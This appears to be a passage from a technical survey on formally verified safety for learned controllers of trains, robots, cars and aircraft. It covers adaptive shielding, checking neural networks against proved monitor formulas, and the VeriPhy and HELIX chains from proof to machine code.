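The software obtains its bounds from measurements ω = θu + φ − η of the actual acceleration, where the measurement error η is normally distributed with mean zero and known standard deviation σ. An expert writes rules in a small inference language that state how measurements may be turned into bounds. Each rule comes with a formula to prove.

To estimate θ, the train needs two measurements i and j with different commands. If uⱼ > uᵢ, subtracting one from the other removes φ:

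```
θ  =  (ωⱼ − ωᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ)  +  (ηⱼ − ηᵢ)/(uⱼ − uᵢ)
```

The software can calculate the first term. It does not know the second, but it knows how large that term is likely to be. For φ, the rule is:

```
uᵢ ≤ 0   →   φ ≤ ωᵢ − θhi·uᵢ + ηᵢ
```

The right-hand side equals φ + (θ − θhi)uᵢ. Both θ − θhi and uᵢ are at most zero, so their product is at least zero and the rule is valid. The rule requires uᵢ ≤ 0 because it could be false for a positive uᵢ. These proofs show, without using probabilities, that a bound would be correct if the errors were known. A general theorem about the language accounts for the randomness.

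Suppose σ is 0.1 m/s² and the train has taken one measurement at full acceleration and one at full braking. The error in the estimate of θ has a standard deviation of 0.047. To obtain a θlo that is wrong with a probability of at most one in a million, the software must subtract 4.75 standard deviations, or 0.22, from the estimate. If it averages 100 such pairs with independent errors, it needs to subtract only 0.022.

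### Spending the failure probability

Each statistical step has a small probability of producing a false bound. The designers limit the sum of these probabilities to a total called the safety budget, and every step uses up part of it. If a step's probability of error exceeds the remaining budget, the software skips the step and keeps the old bounds. Under the main theorem, the system stays safe for its whole run with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget. This holds for a run of any length because keeping the old bounds adds no statistical risk.

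A separate inference policy decides when to use the budget and how much weight each measurement gets. This policy can be learned, because a bad choice only makes the bounds looser, provided the policy must choose measurements without access to their values. If it could pick the most favourable of 100 independent measurements, each with a 1% chance of giving a false bound, the chance of a false bound would be about 63%. Feng and colleagues compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers run many tests and report only the one that worked.

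The software also must not use the same measurement in more than one cycle. A measurement affects the bounds, and the bounds affect what the train does next, so the new state carries some information about the measured value. A policy that observes the new state could use this information to pick favourable measurements after all.

### A track whose slope is unknown

In another version, the slope varies along the track. The train's acceleration is a + f(x), where the unknown function f gives the effect of the slope at position x. The designers know that f is never larger than F, which is less than B, and that it changes by at most k per metre. Measuring the slope at one place therefore bounds its effect at any other place, and the bound loosens by k for every metre between them.

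The controller keeps a number y that is at least f(x) at the current position. While the train moves, y grows at the rate kv, so it remains a valid bound between measurements. The assumed stopping distance takes two steps:

```
D  =  v²/(2(B − F))                          (steepest possible slope all the way)
d  =  v²/(2(B − min(F, y + kD)))             (slope limited by what y allows)
```

The train certainly stops within D, and over that distance the slope effect can grow to at most y + kD. With B = 2 m/s², F = 0.5 m/s², k = 0.001 and y = 0.05, D is 133.3 m at 20 m/s. The slope effect then stays below 0.184 m/s², so the train needs only 110.1 m to stop. If k were 0.01, the local measurement would not help, because the slope could reach its maximum before the train stopped.

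The proof has to show that this estimate does not get worse as the train brakes, even though y keeps growing. The derivative settles it:

```
(y + kv²/(2(B − F)))′  =  kv(1 + v′/(B − F))  ≤  0
```

The train always brakes at B − F or harder, so the second term shrinks at least as fast as y grows. According to Feng and colleagues, no earlier shielding method could express this kind of unknown function.

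### Four case studies

Feng and colleagues tested the method in four simulated case studies. They compared a learner without a shield, a learner with an adaptive shield and a learner whose shield kept its initial bounds. All three could use the improved estimates to choose actions, so comparing the two shielded learners isolates the effect of relaxing the shield. The table gives averages over three training runs and includes two versions of the second case study.

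| Case study | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield | Training crashes, no shield | Test crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Train on varying tracks, precise sensor | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0 |
| Train on varying tracks, noisy sensor | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Robot crossing a river | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
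| Aircraft avoiding another | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

Neither shielded learner crashed in training or testing. Adaptation recovered about half of the reward lost to the fixed shield on the hilly track and most or all of it in the other cases.

On the hilly track, the train starts 1,000 m from a station at 30 m/s and must stop within the last 100 m. The measurement error is uniform, between −0.3 and 0.3 m/s², so the software needs a general inequality to bound the average error. The reward was 7.0 with Hoeffding's inequality and 5.4 with Chebyshev's, which was no better than with the fixed shield. Chebyshev's inequality gives a much looser bound at small probabilities. For 20 measurements and a failure probability of one in a million, Hoeffding's inequality adds 0.35 m/s² to the estimate, while Chebyshev's adds 39 m/s², far more than the 3 m/s² that the designers already knew was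 the maximum slope effect.

The varying tracks tested whether the inference policy can be learned. With a precise sensor and a quickly changing slope, using measurements at every step earned 9.6, compared with 8.5 for using them in batches every 20 steps. With a noisy sensor and a slowly changing slope, the 20-step batches earned more, 8.7 compared with 6.4. The learned policy earned 9.1 in both settings, somewhat less than the better fixed rule in the first setting and more than the better one in the second.

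The robot has to cross a river at night over a bridge whose position it does not know, and its lamp reveals the bridge only within 5 m. The unknown position is part of the safety condition rather than the plant. The adaptive learner learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. The learner with the fixed shield could never cross, so its reward of −5.0 is the penalty for 50 steps of waiting.

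In the last case study, two aircraft meet after 40 seconds, and the learner's aircraft must by then be far enough above or below the other. The other aircraft may follow the rules of the collision avoidance system ACAS X, in which case it will not accelerate towards the learner's altitude. Two independent pieces of evidence can indicate that it complies, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly indicating this for a non-compliant aircraft. The allowed probability of error is 1 in 10 million per encounter, so one piece is not enough. The chance that both are wrong is 1 in 100 million, which is within the limit, so the learner can use a gentler manoeuvre when both indicate compliance.

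In the noisy train setting, smaller budgets led to fewer training crashes. A budget of 10% per episode led to 124 crashes on average, more than without a shield. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows 400 crashes on average in the 4,000 or more episodes of training. A budget of 0.1% led to 0.3 crashes on average, and budgets of 0.001% or less led to none.

The case studies required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. An experienced user could do each of the other five in under an hour. The shield took up at most 15% of the training time.

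### What each method assumes

| | Model update learning | Adaptive shielding |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | One candidate on a finite list | The form of the equations, the initial bounds and the noise model |
| Evidence it can use | Observations that contradict a candidate | Noisy measurements, averaged |
| Guarantee | Certain | Holds with probability at least 1 − ε |

The certainty of model update learning depends on the strong assumption that one of the listed models is exactly right. A continuous quantity such as a braking rate will almost never equal one of three listed values, so the method suits cases with a few distinct possibilities, such as an obstacle that either stands still or moves in a circle. Adaptive shielding can also cover these cases by treating the choice as an unknown that is either 0 or 1, as in the aircraft case study.

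The probability in the adaptive guarantee covers only random measurement errors of the assumed kind. If the accelerometer always reads 0.1 m/s² too low, averaging more readings doesn't remove the error, and φhi may be below the true φ. Very small failure probabilities also depend on how often extreme errors occur, which is hard to confirm by testing. The method assumes the train's position and speed are exact, so errors in those need a separate margin.

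Both methods also assume that what they have learned stays true, since neither restores a discarded candidate or loosens a bound during a run. Suppose the train learns on dry rails that it can brake at 1.85 m/s² or more, and rain then reduces this to 1.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, it may not brake until it is 108.1 m from e, although it now needs 133.3 m to stop, so it stops about 25 m past e. Designers can limit this risk by resetting the bounds regularly, or by modelling the parameter as a function that changes at a limited rate, as with the slope.

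*Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding* describes another adaptive shield, which estimates hidden properties such as mass and friction and forecasts risks while the robot moves. Its guarantee is also probabilistic. In *Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Lu, Gosain and colleagues (2025) start from an approximate model and make the safety filter more cautious to allow for local errors in the model. They tested it on a real wheeled robot, a Turtlebot 2, which learned with little human intervention. The evidence for the two methods with proofs in differential dynamic logic comes from simulations, where the researchers could ensure that the assumptions held.

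## Checking a trained neural network against the monitor before use

A controller monitor normally checks each action while the machine is running. If the neural network will not change after training, engineers can instead use the monitor's formula as a specification and check the network before use, in every state that the safety proof covers. A network that passes never needs an override, because the monitor would accept all its actions. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) develops this method and a tool for it.

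### The formula to check

A trained network with fixed weights is a function g from inputs to an action. Suppose the train's network receives the speed v and the distance d = e − x, and returns an acceleration a⁺. Leaving aside the clock, which other software resets, the network must satisfy this formula for all v and d:

```
Inv → Mon,  where a⁺ = g(v, d)

Inv  ≡  v ≥ 0 ∧ v²/(2B) ≤ d
Mon  ≡  a⁺ = −B ∨ (a⁺ = A ∧ vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ d)
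```

States outside the invariant don't matter, because a train that starts inside it and takes only permitted actions never reaches them. The software therefore searches for a counterexample, a state that satisfies Inv but in which the network's action violates Mon. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier finds that no counterexample exists, the safety formula stays valid with the network in place of the control envelope:

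```
Init → [(g; Plant)*] Safe
```

A hybrid program that behaves exactly like the network gives this formula its meaning. The program does not have to be verified in KeYmaera X, which is not designed for calculations with thousands of weights. The envelope's induction proof also applies to the network, because the envelope allows the network's action in every state that satisfies the invariant.

For example, suppose training produces a network that accelerates whenever d ≥ 7v and brakes otherwise. At 20 m/s it accelerates only with at least 140 m left, which is more than the 130.75 m the guard requires. It passes every test at speeds from 1 to 21 m/s. But the required distance grows with the square of the speed, while the network's threshold grows only linearly. At 25 m/s with 175 m left, the network accelerates although the guard requires 194.5 m, and the train passes e by 19.5 m even if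 it brakes from then on. The search would also find counterexamples at very low speeds. If the train is standing 50 cm before e, the network accelerates, and the train ends up at least 25 cm past e.

### From a curved formula to linear queries

Most networks that verifiers can handle consist of ReLU neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network's input space divides into many flat-sided regions. Within each region, no neuron switches between these two cases, so the whole network is a single linear function.

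Verifiers such as nnenum and Marabou make use of this structure, but they accept only linear conditions in a fixed format. The monitor contains v² because stopping distances do, so the check is nonlinear even though the network is piecewise linear. The monitor's nested "and" and "or" don't fit the format either. An algorithm called Mosaic translates the check in four steps:

1. It encloses each curve between straight lines. For speeds from 20 to 22 m/s, for instance, the distance in the train's guard lies between 12v − 109.5 and 12v − 109.25, so the two lines locate it to within 25 cm. The algorithm keeps the exact curve for the last step.
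2. It divides the inputs into pieces that do not overlap and lists the potentially unsafe outputs for each piece. Every piece gives one query in the verifier's format.
3. The verifier nnenum searches each piece for inputs that lead to one of these outputs. It returns them as regions in which the network is a single linear function.
4. An arithmetic solver checks each region against the exact curve and discards false alarms caused by the straight lines. This is much easier than giving the solver the whole network, because the only unknowns left are the network's inputs.

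The division into pieces greatly reduces the work. For one of the collision-avoidance networks described below, simply expanding the formula could have produced 39 trillion combinations of conditions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

Teuber and colleagues prove that Mosaic is sound and complete for piecewise linear networks, polynomial formulas and bounded input ranges, meaning that it reports "unsafe" exactly when some input in the range violates the formula. Its worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons and doubly exponentially with the number of inputs. The safety theorem also covers networks with smooth neurons, such as sigmoids, but the tool handles only ReLU networks. KeYmaera X's small core does not check the tool's verdict, so the verdict's reliability depends on the programs that compute it, including nnenum and the solver Z3.

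### Results for cruise control

Teuber and colleagues first tried the method on a car that follows another car driving at constant speed. They trained one network with two layers of 64 neurons and another with four such layers. Each check took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network and on how closely the straight lines followed the curves.

The larger network chose an unsafe action for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these actions led to crashes in simulation. The researchers trained it further, starting about 13% of the runs in the regions where the check had found counterexamples. After two rounds of this, the only remaining counterexamples were at distances of 0.08 or less, on a scale that went up to 100. The tool proved the network safe everywhere else, and the researchers suggest emergency braking as a fallback for the remaining cases.

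Most other tools for this task start from a set of states and calculate forward in time which states the network and the plant could reach together. Their approximation errors build up with each step, so they cover only a limited time. One such tool, NNV, took 711 seconds to show that the retrained network was safe for 0.1 seconds from 0.009% of the states, and three others reached no conclusion. Mosaic took 124 seconds to show that the network was safe from practically all the states, with no time limit on the guarantee. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because Mosaic started from a finished safety proof and the other tools had only the equations. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes forward calculation as still the predominant approach. *Closing the Loop* (2026), which presents a newer verifier, also defines safety over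 a fixed number of steps.

### Results for collision avoidance

The next test used networks that other researchers had built to imitate ACAS X. Each network has six layers of 45 neurons and advises the pilot to climb, to descend, or to avoid doing one of these. The previous advisory determines which network is used. Teuber and colleagues took the envelope and the invariant from an existing proof in differential dynamic logic. They then checked eight networks for encounters with an aircraft in level flight, 6 to 40 seconds before a possible near-collision.

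| Previous advisory | Result | Time | Counterexample regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 h | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 h | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
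| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

The long times are for finding every counterexample region. Finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes. In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb, the network reverses the instruction to a descent, and the aircraft nearly collide 6 seconds later.

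The two safe results apply only to level flight and leave out the advisory "clear of conflict". When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. Even in level flight, the two results don't make the whole system safe, because if one of the safe networks advises a climb, the network for climbing makes the next decision, and that network failed the check.

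Completeness mattered in practice for the "do not climb" network, where the straight-line approximation produced only false counterexamples and the exact check in the last step was needed to dismiss them.

In a third case study, Teuber and colleagues trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in random wind. It flew 30,000 time steps without a crash, but the check then found potentially unsafe actions for large parts of the input space. These actions cause harm only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never occurred in the simulated wind.

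### The highway study

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* applies the method to its single-lane highway model, in which the reaction time and the braking force may vary within bounds. The researchers proved safety in KeYmaera X for two cases, one where the controlled car is behind another car and one where it is ahead. In the second case, a faster car may come up from behind, and the fallback is to accelerate. To an observer moving at the speed limit, both cars seem to drift backwards and accelerating looks like braking, so the researchers could reuse the argument from the first case.

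The network scores three actions (brake, hold speed, accelerate) rather than outputting an acceleration, and the car takes the action with the highest score. The researchers therefore proved that a controller of this form stays within the envelope if it satisfies the same safety conditions. They also simplified the monitor to refer only to the network's inputs and outputs, and proved it equivalent to the original under stated assumptions about the surrounding software.

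All these proofs succeeded, but both networks that the researchers trained failed the check. The crashes in the table come from simulations that started from the counterexamples.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the check | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Crashes in ordinary simulated traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when the car in front brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

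A counterexample is an action that the proof doesn't cover, and it leads to a crash only if the other car behaves badly enough. This is why the first network crashed much more often when the car in front braked hard. The researchers traced this weakness to the simulator, which gave the network little opportunity to learn what to do in an emergency. In the simulator, other cars seldom brake hard, the controlled car always has full braking power, and runs seem to start from only a small part of the possible states.

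For the second network, the researchers made the car in front more likely to brake hard during training and started most runs from states where a crash was avoidable. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons to speed up the check. The network then drove 1,000 test runs behind a hard-braking car without a crash, but the check still found the 11,059 regions in the table. The numbers for the two networks are not directly comparable, because the second check covered up to five cars and assumed a fixed braking force.

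In 221 of the simulations for the second network, the car would have crashed even with full braking, which the proof rules out. This happened because the simulator moves each car in small time steps and treats its speed as constant during each step. For example, a train that should brake from 20 m/s to a stop in 100 m takes 101 m if it moves through each 0.1-second step at the speed it had when the step began. With shorter steps, these crashes disappeared, but almost all the crashes caused by the network's decisions remained.

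The researchers treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because the written specification supported the model. They acknowledge that this is not always the right choice and that a written specification may not exist. The check can find a disagreement between a network and a model, but a person still has to decide which one describes the road accurately.

### Checking in advance or at every step

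| | Controller monitor at runtime | Check before use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One formula in every control cycle | Minutes to hours of computing, then nothing |
| Networks it can handle | Any, even if the weights are secret | ReLU networks with known weights, up to 270 neurons in the 2024 experiments |
| After retraining | Nothing changes | The check has to run again |
| If an action fails | The fallback replaces it | Engineers retrain the network or add a fallback for the states concerned |

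Without protection, the first highway network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs in which the car ahead braked hard and the controlled car's brakes were at their weakest. With a runtime monitor and a fallback controller, it had no crashes in these runs, and its average reward rose from 5.4 to 16.5. Justified speculative control gave the same result.

Checking a network in advance is most valuable when there is no good fallback, or when the machine chooses from a continuous range of actions and it is hard to pick a replacement. It also shows engineers where the network is weak before anyone relies on it. But changing even one weight invalidates the result. The safety proof and the formula remain valid, so only the search has to run again. A network that keeps learning in service would therefore need a new search after every update.

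If a network fails the check, further training may not remove every counterexample. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) therefore moves verification into training. In every iteration, its method estimates which states the machine could reach and uses this estimate to adjust the network.

A controller monitor takes little compute, so even after a network passes the check, designers can keep the monitor running to protect against errors in the verifier or in the software that runs the network.

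### Why the model monitor has to stay

The highway study describes networks that pass the check as suitable for use without monitoring. This holds only for the controller monitor, because the check covers the network's decisions and not the plant's behaviour. If the brakes are weaker than modelled, a train with a verified network can still run past e, even though the controller monitor would have permitted every decision.

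A model monitor can detect the weak brakes from the train's motion. The software also has to check at the start of the journey that the state satisfies Init. After an alarm from the model monitor, the proof behind a verified network's decisions no longer applies, so the network needs a fallback or an extra safety margin, as any other controller would.

### Later work on dosing, drones and rounding

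*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) divides the verification in a similar way for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. The network must choose each dose so that the current concentration plus the peak caused by the new dose stays below a limit. For a given patient, the peak is a fixed multiple of the dose, so this condition is linear and Marabou can check it without an algorithm like Mosaic. A proof in Rocq, a general-purpose theorem prover, shows that the condition keeps the concentration below the limit for any number of doses.

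Rocq accepts the verifier's result as an unproved assumption, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the guarantee. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well the network treats patients, and a network that always gave almost no treatment would satisfy the same condition.

The method needs a proven envelope to start from, and some machines don't have one. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) reports that its drone's motion was too complex for KeYmaera X and similar tools, so it had to replace its goal with two weaker ones. One ignores the overall motion, and the other covers only a limited time.

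Another gap is that the check treats the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a computer rounds every intermediate result. If a network accelerates right up to the limit of the guard, a rounding error can take it just beyond that limit, where the proof no longer applies. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) models the problem as a game in which one player chooses the control actions and the other slightly changes the sensor readings, calculations and commands. If the first player can stay safe whatever the second does within fixed bounds, the guarantee also covers rounding errors within those bounds.

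## From the proved formula to the running program

Rounding can make the monitor wrong. The train's guard is a formula about real numbers, but the onboard computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits. Suppose it uses 32-bit floating-point numbers and measures positions from a point 1,000 km before e. Near e, the positions it can store are 6.25 cm apart. A train moving at 20 m/s with 130.72 m left is at 999,869.28 m, which the computer rounds to 999,869.25 m. The calculated distance is exactly 130.75 m, the shortest at which the guard allows acceleration at this speed, so the train accelerates and passes e by 3 cm.

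Rounding is one of six gaps between a monitor formula and the machine code that runs on the train.

| Gap | What could go wrong on the train |
|---|---|
| Real numbers and finite precision | The computer rounds 130.72 m to 130.75 m |
| Nondeterministic model and concrete program | The envelope permits two actions, and the code that picks one has a bug |
| Translation to source code | A programmer writes T instead of T², which no test with T = 1 s would reveal |
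| Compiler | A faulty optimisation removes the check |
| Prover | A bug in the prover lets it accept a false formula |
| Drivers for sensors and actuators | The distance driver returns feet, so the monitor takes 100 m for 328 m |

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool chain of the same name that turns a verified hybrid program into machine code and carries the safety proof through to that code. It needs three theorem provers. KeYmaera X can reason about differential equations but not about machine arithmetic. The other two are general-purpose provers. Isabelle/HOL already had a formal definition of differential dynamic logic and good libraries for machine arithmetic, and HOL4 has a verified compiler.

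| Stage | Prover | Link to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid program with controller and plant | KeYmaera X | Every run is safe |
| Sandbox with monitors and fallback | KeYmaera X | Every run is safe, as long as the observed motion passes the monitor |
| Sandbox in interval arithmetic | Isabelle/HOL | Every run corresponds to a run in real arithmetic |
| Source code in CakeML | HOL4 | Every run corresponds to a run of the sandbox in interval arithmetic |
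| Machine code | HOL4 | The machine code behaves like the source code |

### From the model to the sandbox

The user supplies a hybrid program, its loop invariant and a safety proof. VeriPhy then generates a second hybrid program, the sandbox, which surrounds the untrusted controller. For the train, it would look roughly like this, with CM for the controller monitor and MM for the model monitor:

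```
x := *; v := *; ?Init;              read the starting state and check it
( a⁺ := *;                          ask the untrusted controller
  (?CM ∪ a⁺ := −B);                 keep its action if CM accepts, or brake
  a := a⁺;                          carry out the action
  x⁺ := *; v⁺ := *; t⁺ := *;        read the sensors
  ?MM;                              check the motion
  x := x⁺; v := v⁺; t := t⁺ )*      store the readings and repeat
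```

The sandbox contains no differential equation, so the real train's motion enters the program only as new readings. Because runs that fail a test don't count, the theorem `Init → [Sandbox] Safe` covers the journey only up to the first alarm from the model monitor. KeYmaera X proves the theorem from the correctness of the two monitors and the fallback.

The example in the paper is a robot that drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d. It may drive at any speed up to V if d ≥ TV, and it may always stop. An exact model monitor would require the distance to shrink by precisely vt⁺. VeriPhy instead takes a looser condition from the safety proof:

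```
0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T  ∧  d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺)
```

The robot must have enough room to continue at its commanded speed for the rest of the cycle, which is at most 2.2 cm at 10 cm/s with T = 0.22 s. This monitor raises no alarm if the robot drives twice as fast as commanded while still 50 cm from the obstacle, so it gives less warning of a fault than an exact monitor, but it tolerates small deviations. Any reading it accepts after a permitted action also satisfies the invariant, so the induction can restart after an earlier alarm.

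### Checking the prover's work

To guard against a bug in KeYmaera X, Bohrer and colleagues made it export each proof as a list of steps that a separate program can check. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that if this checker accepts a proof and all the real arithmetic in it is correct, the conclusion is true. Unless the arithmetic is wrong, a false conclusion would then require errors in the cores of both provers.

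The sandbox proofs have up to about 200,000 steps, and tests on shorter proofs suggested that checking them inside Isabelle/HOL would take days. The researchers therefore translated the checker by hand into HOL4 and compiled it. The compiled version checked the robot's proof in 6.5 seconds.

The checker still accepts the arithmetic results without proof, because solvers that produce proofs of their answers were not yet fast enough for problems of this size.

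### Interval arithmetic on the train's guard

VeriPhy replaces every real number with an interval, stored as a lower and an upper bound that are both 32-bit integers. Calculations round the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value stays inside the interval. A comparison can then be true, false or unknown.

VeriPhy's arithmetic has no division, so the train's guard needs multiplying by 2B first:

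```
2BvT + ABT² + (v + AT)²  ≤  2B(e − x)
```

At 20 m/s the left side is 523. The result depends on the interval for the distance:

| Distance left | Right side | Guard | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130.8 to 130.9 m | 523.2 to 523.6 | true | may accelerate |
| 130.7 to 130.8 m | 522.8 to 523.2 | unknown | brakes |
| 130.6 to 130.7 m | 522.4 to 522.8 | false | brakes |

A distance known only to lie between 130.7 and 130.8 m could be on either side of the 130.75 m threshold, so the result of the check is unknown. The sandbox treats an unknown result as a failure and brakes. If the true distance is 130.79 m, this is a false alarm. The sandbox can't accept a false guard, because it counts a guard as true only if it holds for every value in the intervals. The model monitor follows the same rule and raises an alarm unless its condition is definitely true.

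Uncertainty about the speed widens the doubtful zone. If the speed lies between 19.9 and 20.1 m/s, the left side lies between 518.4 and 527.6, and the train needs about 131.9 m for the guard to be definitely true.

Intervals also prevent overflow from causing unsafe acceleration. If the software counts distance in millimetres and time in seconds, then above about 43 m/s (156 km/h) the left side of the guard exceeds 2.1 billion, the largest number that fits in a signed 32-bit integer. On most processors it would wrap round to a negative number, and the guard would permit acceleration at any distance. VeriPhy sets the upper bound to infinity, so the guard is false and the train can only brake. Coarser units would avoid the overflow.

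Bohrer and colleagues proved three facts about this arithmetic in Isabelle/HOL. The interval for an expression contains its real value. A formula that comes out definitely true or definitely false has the same truth value in real arithmetic. Every run of a program on intervals has a corresponding run on real numbers inside those intervals, so the safety of the sandbox carries over to its interval version.

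### From the sandbox to machine code

The next stage is a program in CakeML, a language based on Standard ML with a compiler verified in HOL4. The program uses the untrusted controller's action if the controller monitor's result is definitely true and the fallback otherwise, which removes the remaining nondeterminism. The sandbox allows the fallback in all other cases because its fallback branch has no test.

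The program calls six external functions that the user must provide. They supply the constants, read the sensors, ask the untrusted controller for an action, carry out an action, check whether to stop, and respond to an alarm from the model monitor. A specification of about 150 lines in HOL4 defines what each function must do. After such an alarm, the verified loop ends and the user's own code takes over. That code can brake, but the proof doesn't cover it.

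The HOL4 theorem assumes that the program eventually receives a signal to stop. It leaves three possible outcomes:

- The starting state fails the initial check, and the program does nothing.
- The program runs until the stop signal, and its run corresponds to a run of the sandbox.
- The same holds until the model monitor raises an alarm.

The compiler's correctness theorem extends this result to machine code for processors such as ARM and x64, except that the program may also run out of memory.

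Together, the theorems give the end-to-end guarantee. If the model has a safety proof, the external functions meet their specification, and the program ends on a stop signal without running out of memory, then the numbers in the machine correspond to a real state that satisfies the safety condition. For the train, that means x ≤ e.

### What still has to be trusted

The guarantee depends on the cores of Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, which together have about 12,000 lines of code, the arithmetic solver, the translation between the two provers, and the hand-written program that reads in the exported proofs. The processor must also behave as the compiler's proof assumes. VeriPhy also assumes that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's memory, a problem other researchers have studied separately.

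The drivers are probably where the guarantee is weakest, because their specification requires the readings to match the true state. VeriPhy's program represents each reading as a single exact number. Bohrer and colleagues note that wider intervals could represent sensor error in principle, but the generated code doesn't use them.

No theorem in the chain limits how long a control cycle takes. The model monitor can detect a late cycle from the clock, but only after the delay has occurred. To make the timing more predictable, the program clears unused memory at the end of every cycle rather than at irregular intervals. A slow learner is a bigger problem because the sandbox waits for its output. A separate timer would have to trigger the brakes if that output is late.

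### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer and colleagues tested the robot's sandbox on a GoPiGo3, an inexpensive robot built around a Raspberry Pi. Its laser sensor measured distances to within 3 cm and detected about 94% of obstacles. The robot drove at up to 25 cm/s and needed about 2.5 cm to stop. The model assumes that the robot can stop instantly, so the researchers subtracted a margin from the measured distance to make the robot behave almost as if it could.

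A control cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because the sensor had only a Python driver. The paper doesn't give the monitors' share of that time. The researchers set T to 220 milliseconds, so the robot could no longer drive when the obstacle was less than 5.5 cm away.

The robot started 75 cm from an obstacle. One controller drove at a constant speed and stopped in time, so the controller monitor did not intervene. A deliberately faulty controller sped up near the obstacle. The controller monitor rejected its command, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 cm from it. The robot also followed an obstacle that moved away, and it stopped before reaching one that came closer.

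In simulation, small sensor disturbances caused no alarm, but large ones and an obstacle that moved maliciously triggered the model monitor. The paper's text reports that the fallback then kept the simulated robot safe, but the plot's caption mentions collisions caused by the environment. Both may be true, since a moving obstacle can hit a robot that has already stopped.

These tests show individual runs and don't measure how often alarms occur. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) give alarm rates for a simulated car that had to follow a path to within 1 m. They used VeriPhy with four hand-written steering controllers and amateur human drivers. The table shows how often each monitor's condition failed.

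| Track | Controller monitor, software | Controller monitor, human | Model monitor, software | Model monitor, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium turns | 0.1–0.5% | 1.1% | 8–37% | 41% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 1.0–4.7% | 3.6% | 4–19% | 21% |
| Wide curves, high speed | 0.2% | 0.3% | 66% | 48% |

The controller monitor rarely intervened, so the envelope was not too strict for ordinary driving. The model monitor raised far more alarms because the simulator's physics is more complicated than the model's. Rough steering and drifting off the path at high speed made the mismatch worse. One steering controller could not complete the fast track.

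Bohrer and colleagues report no safety violations and write that the formal guarantees apply most of the time. On the fast track, however, the model monitor failed in 66% of cases for the software that finished, so the guarantees applied only about a third of the time. Neither the robot tests nor these simulations used a learned controller.

### Generating C or floating-point code

A simpler route is to generate C code from the monitor formula and compile it in the usual way. *HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this with SPIRAL, a program that generates fast numerical code. The basic version returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, and nobody has proved that the translation, the compiler or the rounding preserves the formula's meaning. Another version also estimates the rounding error as it runs and returns −1 if the result is inconclusive, but it is equally unverified.

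HELIX is a verified alternative to this C route. Its example is a monitor, proved sound in KeYmaera X, for a robot that must avoid a moving obstacle. For a stationary obstacle, the monitor requires the same distance as the train's guard, 130.75 m at 20 m/s, because the two formulas differ only in how their terms are arranged. SPIRAL finds ways to speed up the calculation, and HELIX uses one only if a lemma in the theorem prover Coq covers it.

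HELIX uses 64-bit floating-point numbers and bounds the worst rounding error once, before use, whereas VeriPhy calculates error bounds in every cycle. For speeds up to 20 m/s and coordinates up to 5 km from the origin, the errors on the two sides of the comparison total at most 1.11 × 10⁻¹² m. The program requires the distance to exceed the threshold by at least this margin, which is too small to have any practical effect on how soon the robot stops.

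The proof ends at LLVM IR, a low-level language that must still be compiled to machine code. Zaliva and colleagues write that no verified compiler for that step exists yet. HELIX covers the monitor formula but not the surrounding loop, the fallback or a model monitor. It also takes the KeYmaera X result as given, and a new monitor requires some manual proof work.

Engineers can also check C code after it is generated. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) is about Copilot, a tool that generates C monitors. The paper's list of ways to verify such code includes translation validation, which proves after compilation that one particular program is correct, and proof-carrying code, in which the compiler adds annotations that another tool can check. Neither requires verifying the whole compiler. But a proof that the C code matches the monitor doesn't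 establish that the monitor's condition keeps a physical machine safe.

### Industrial controllers and timed automata

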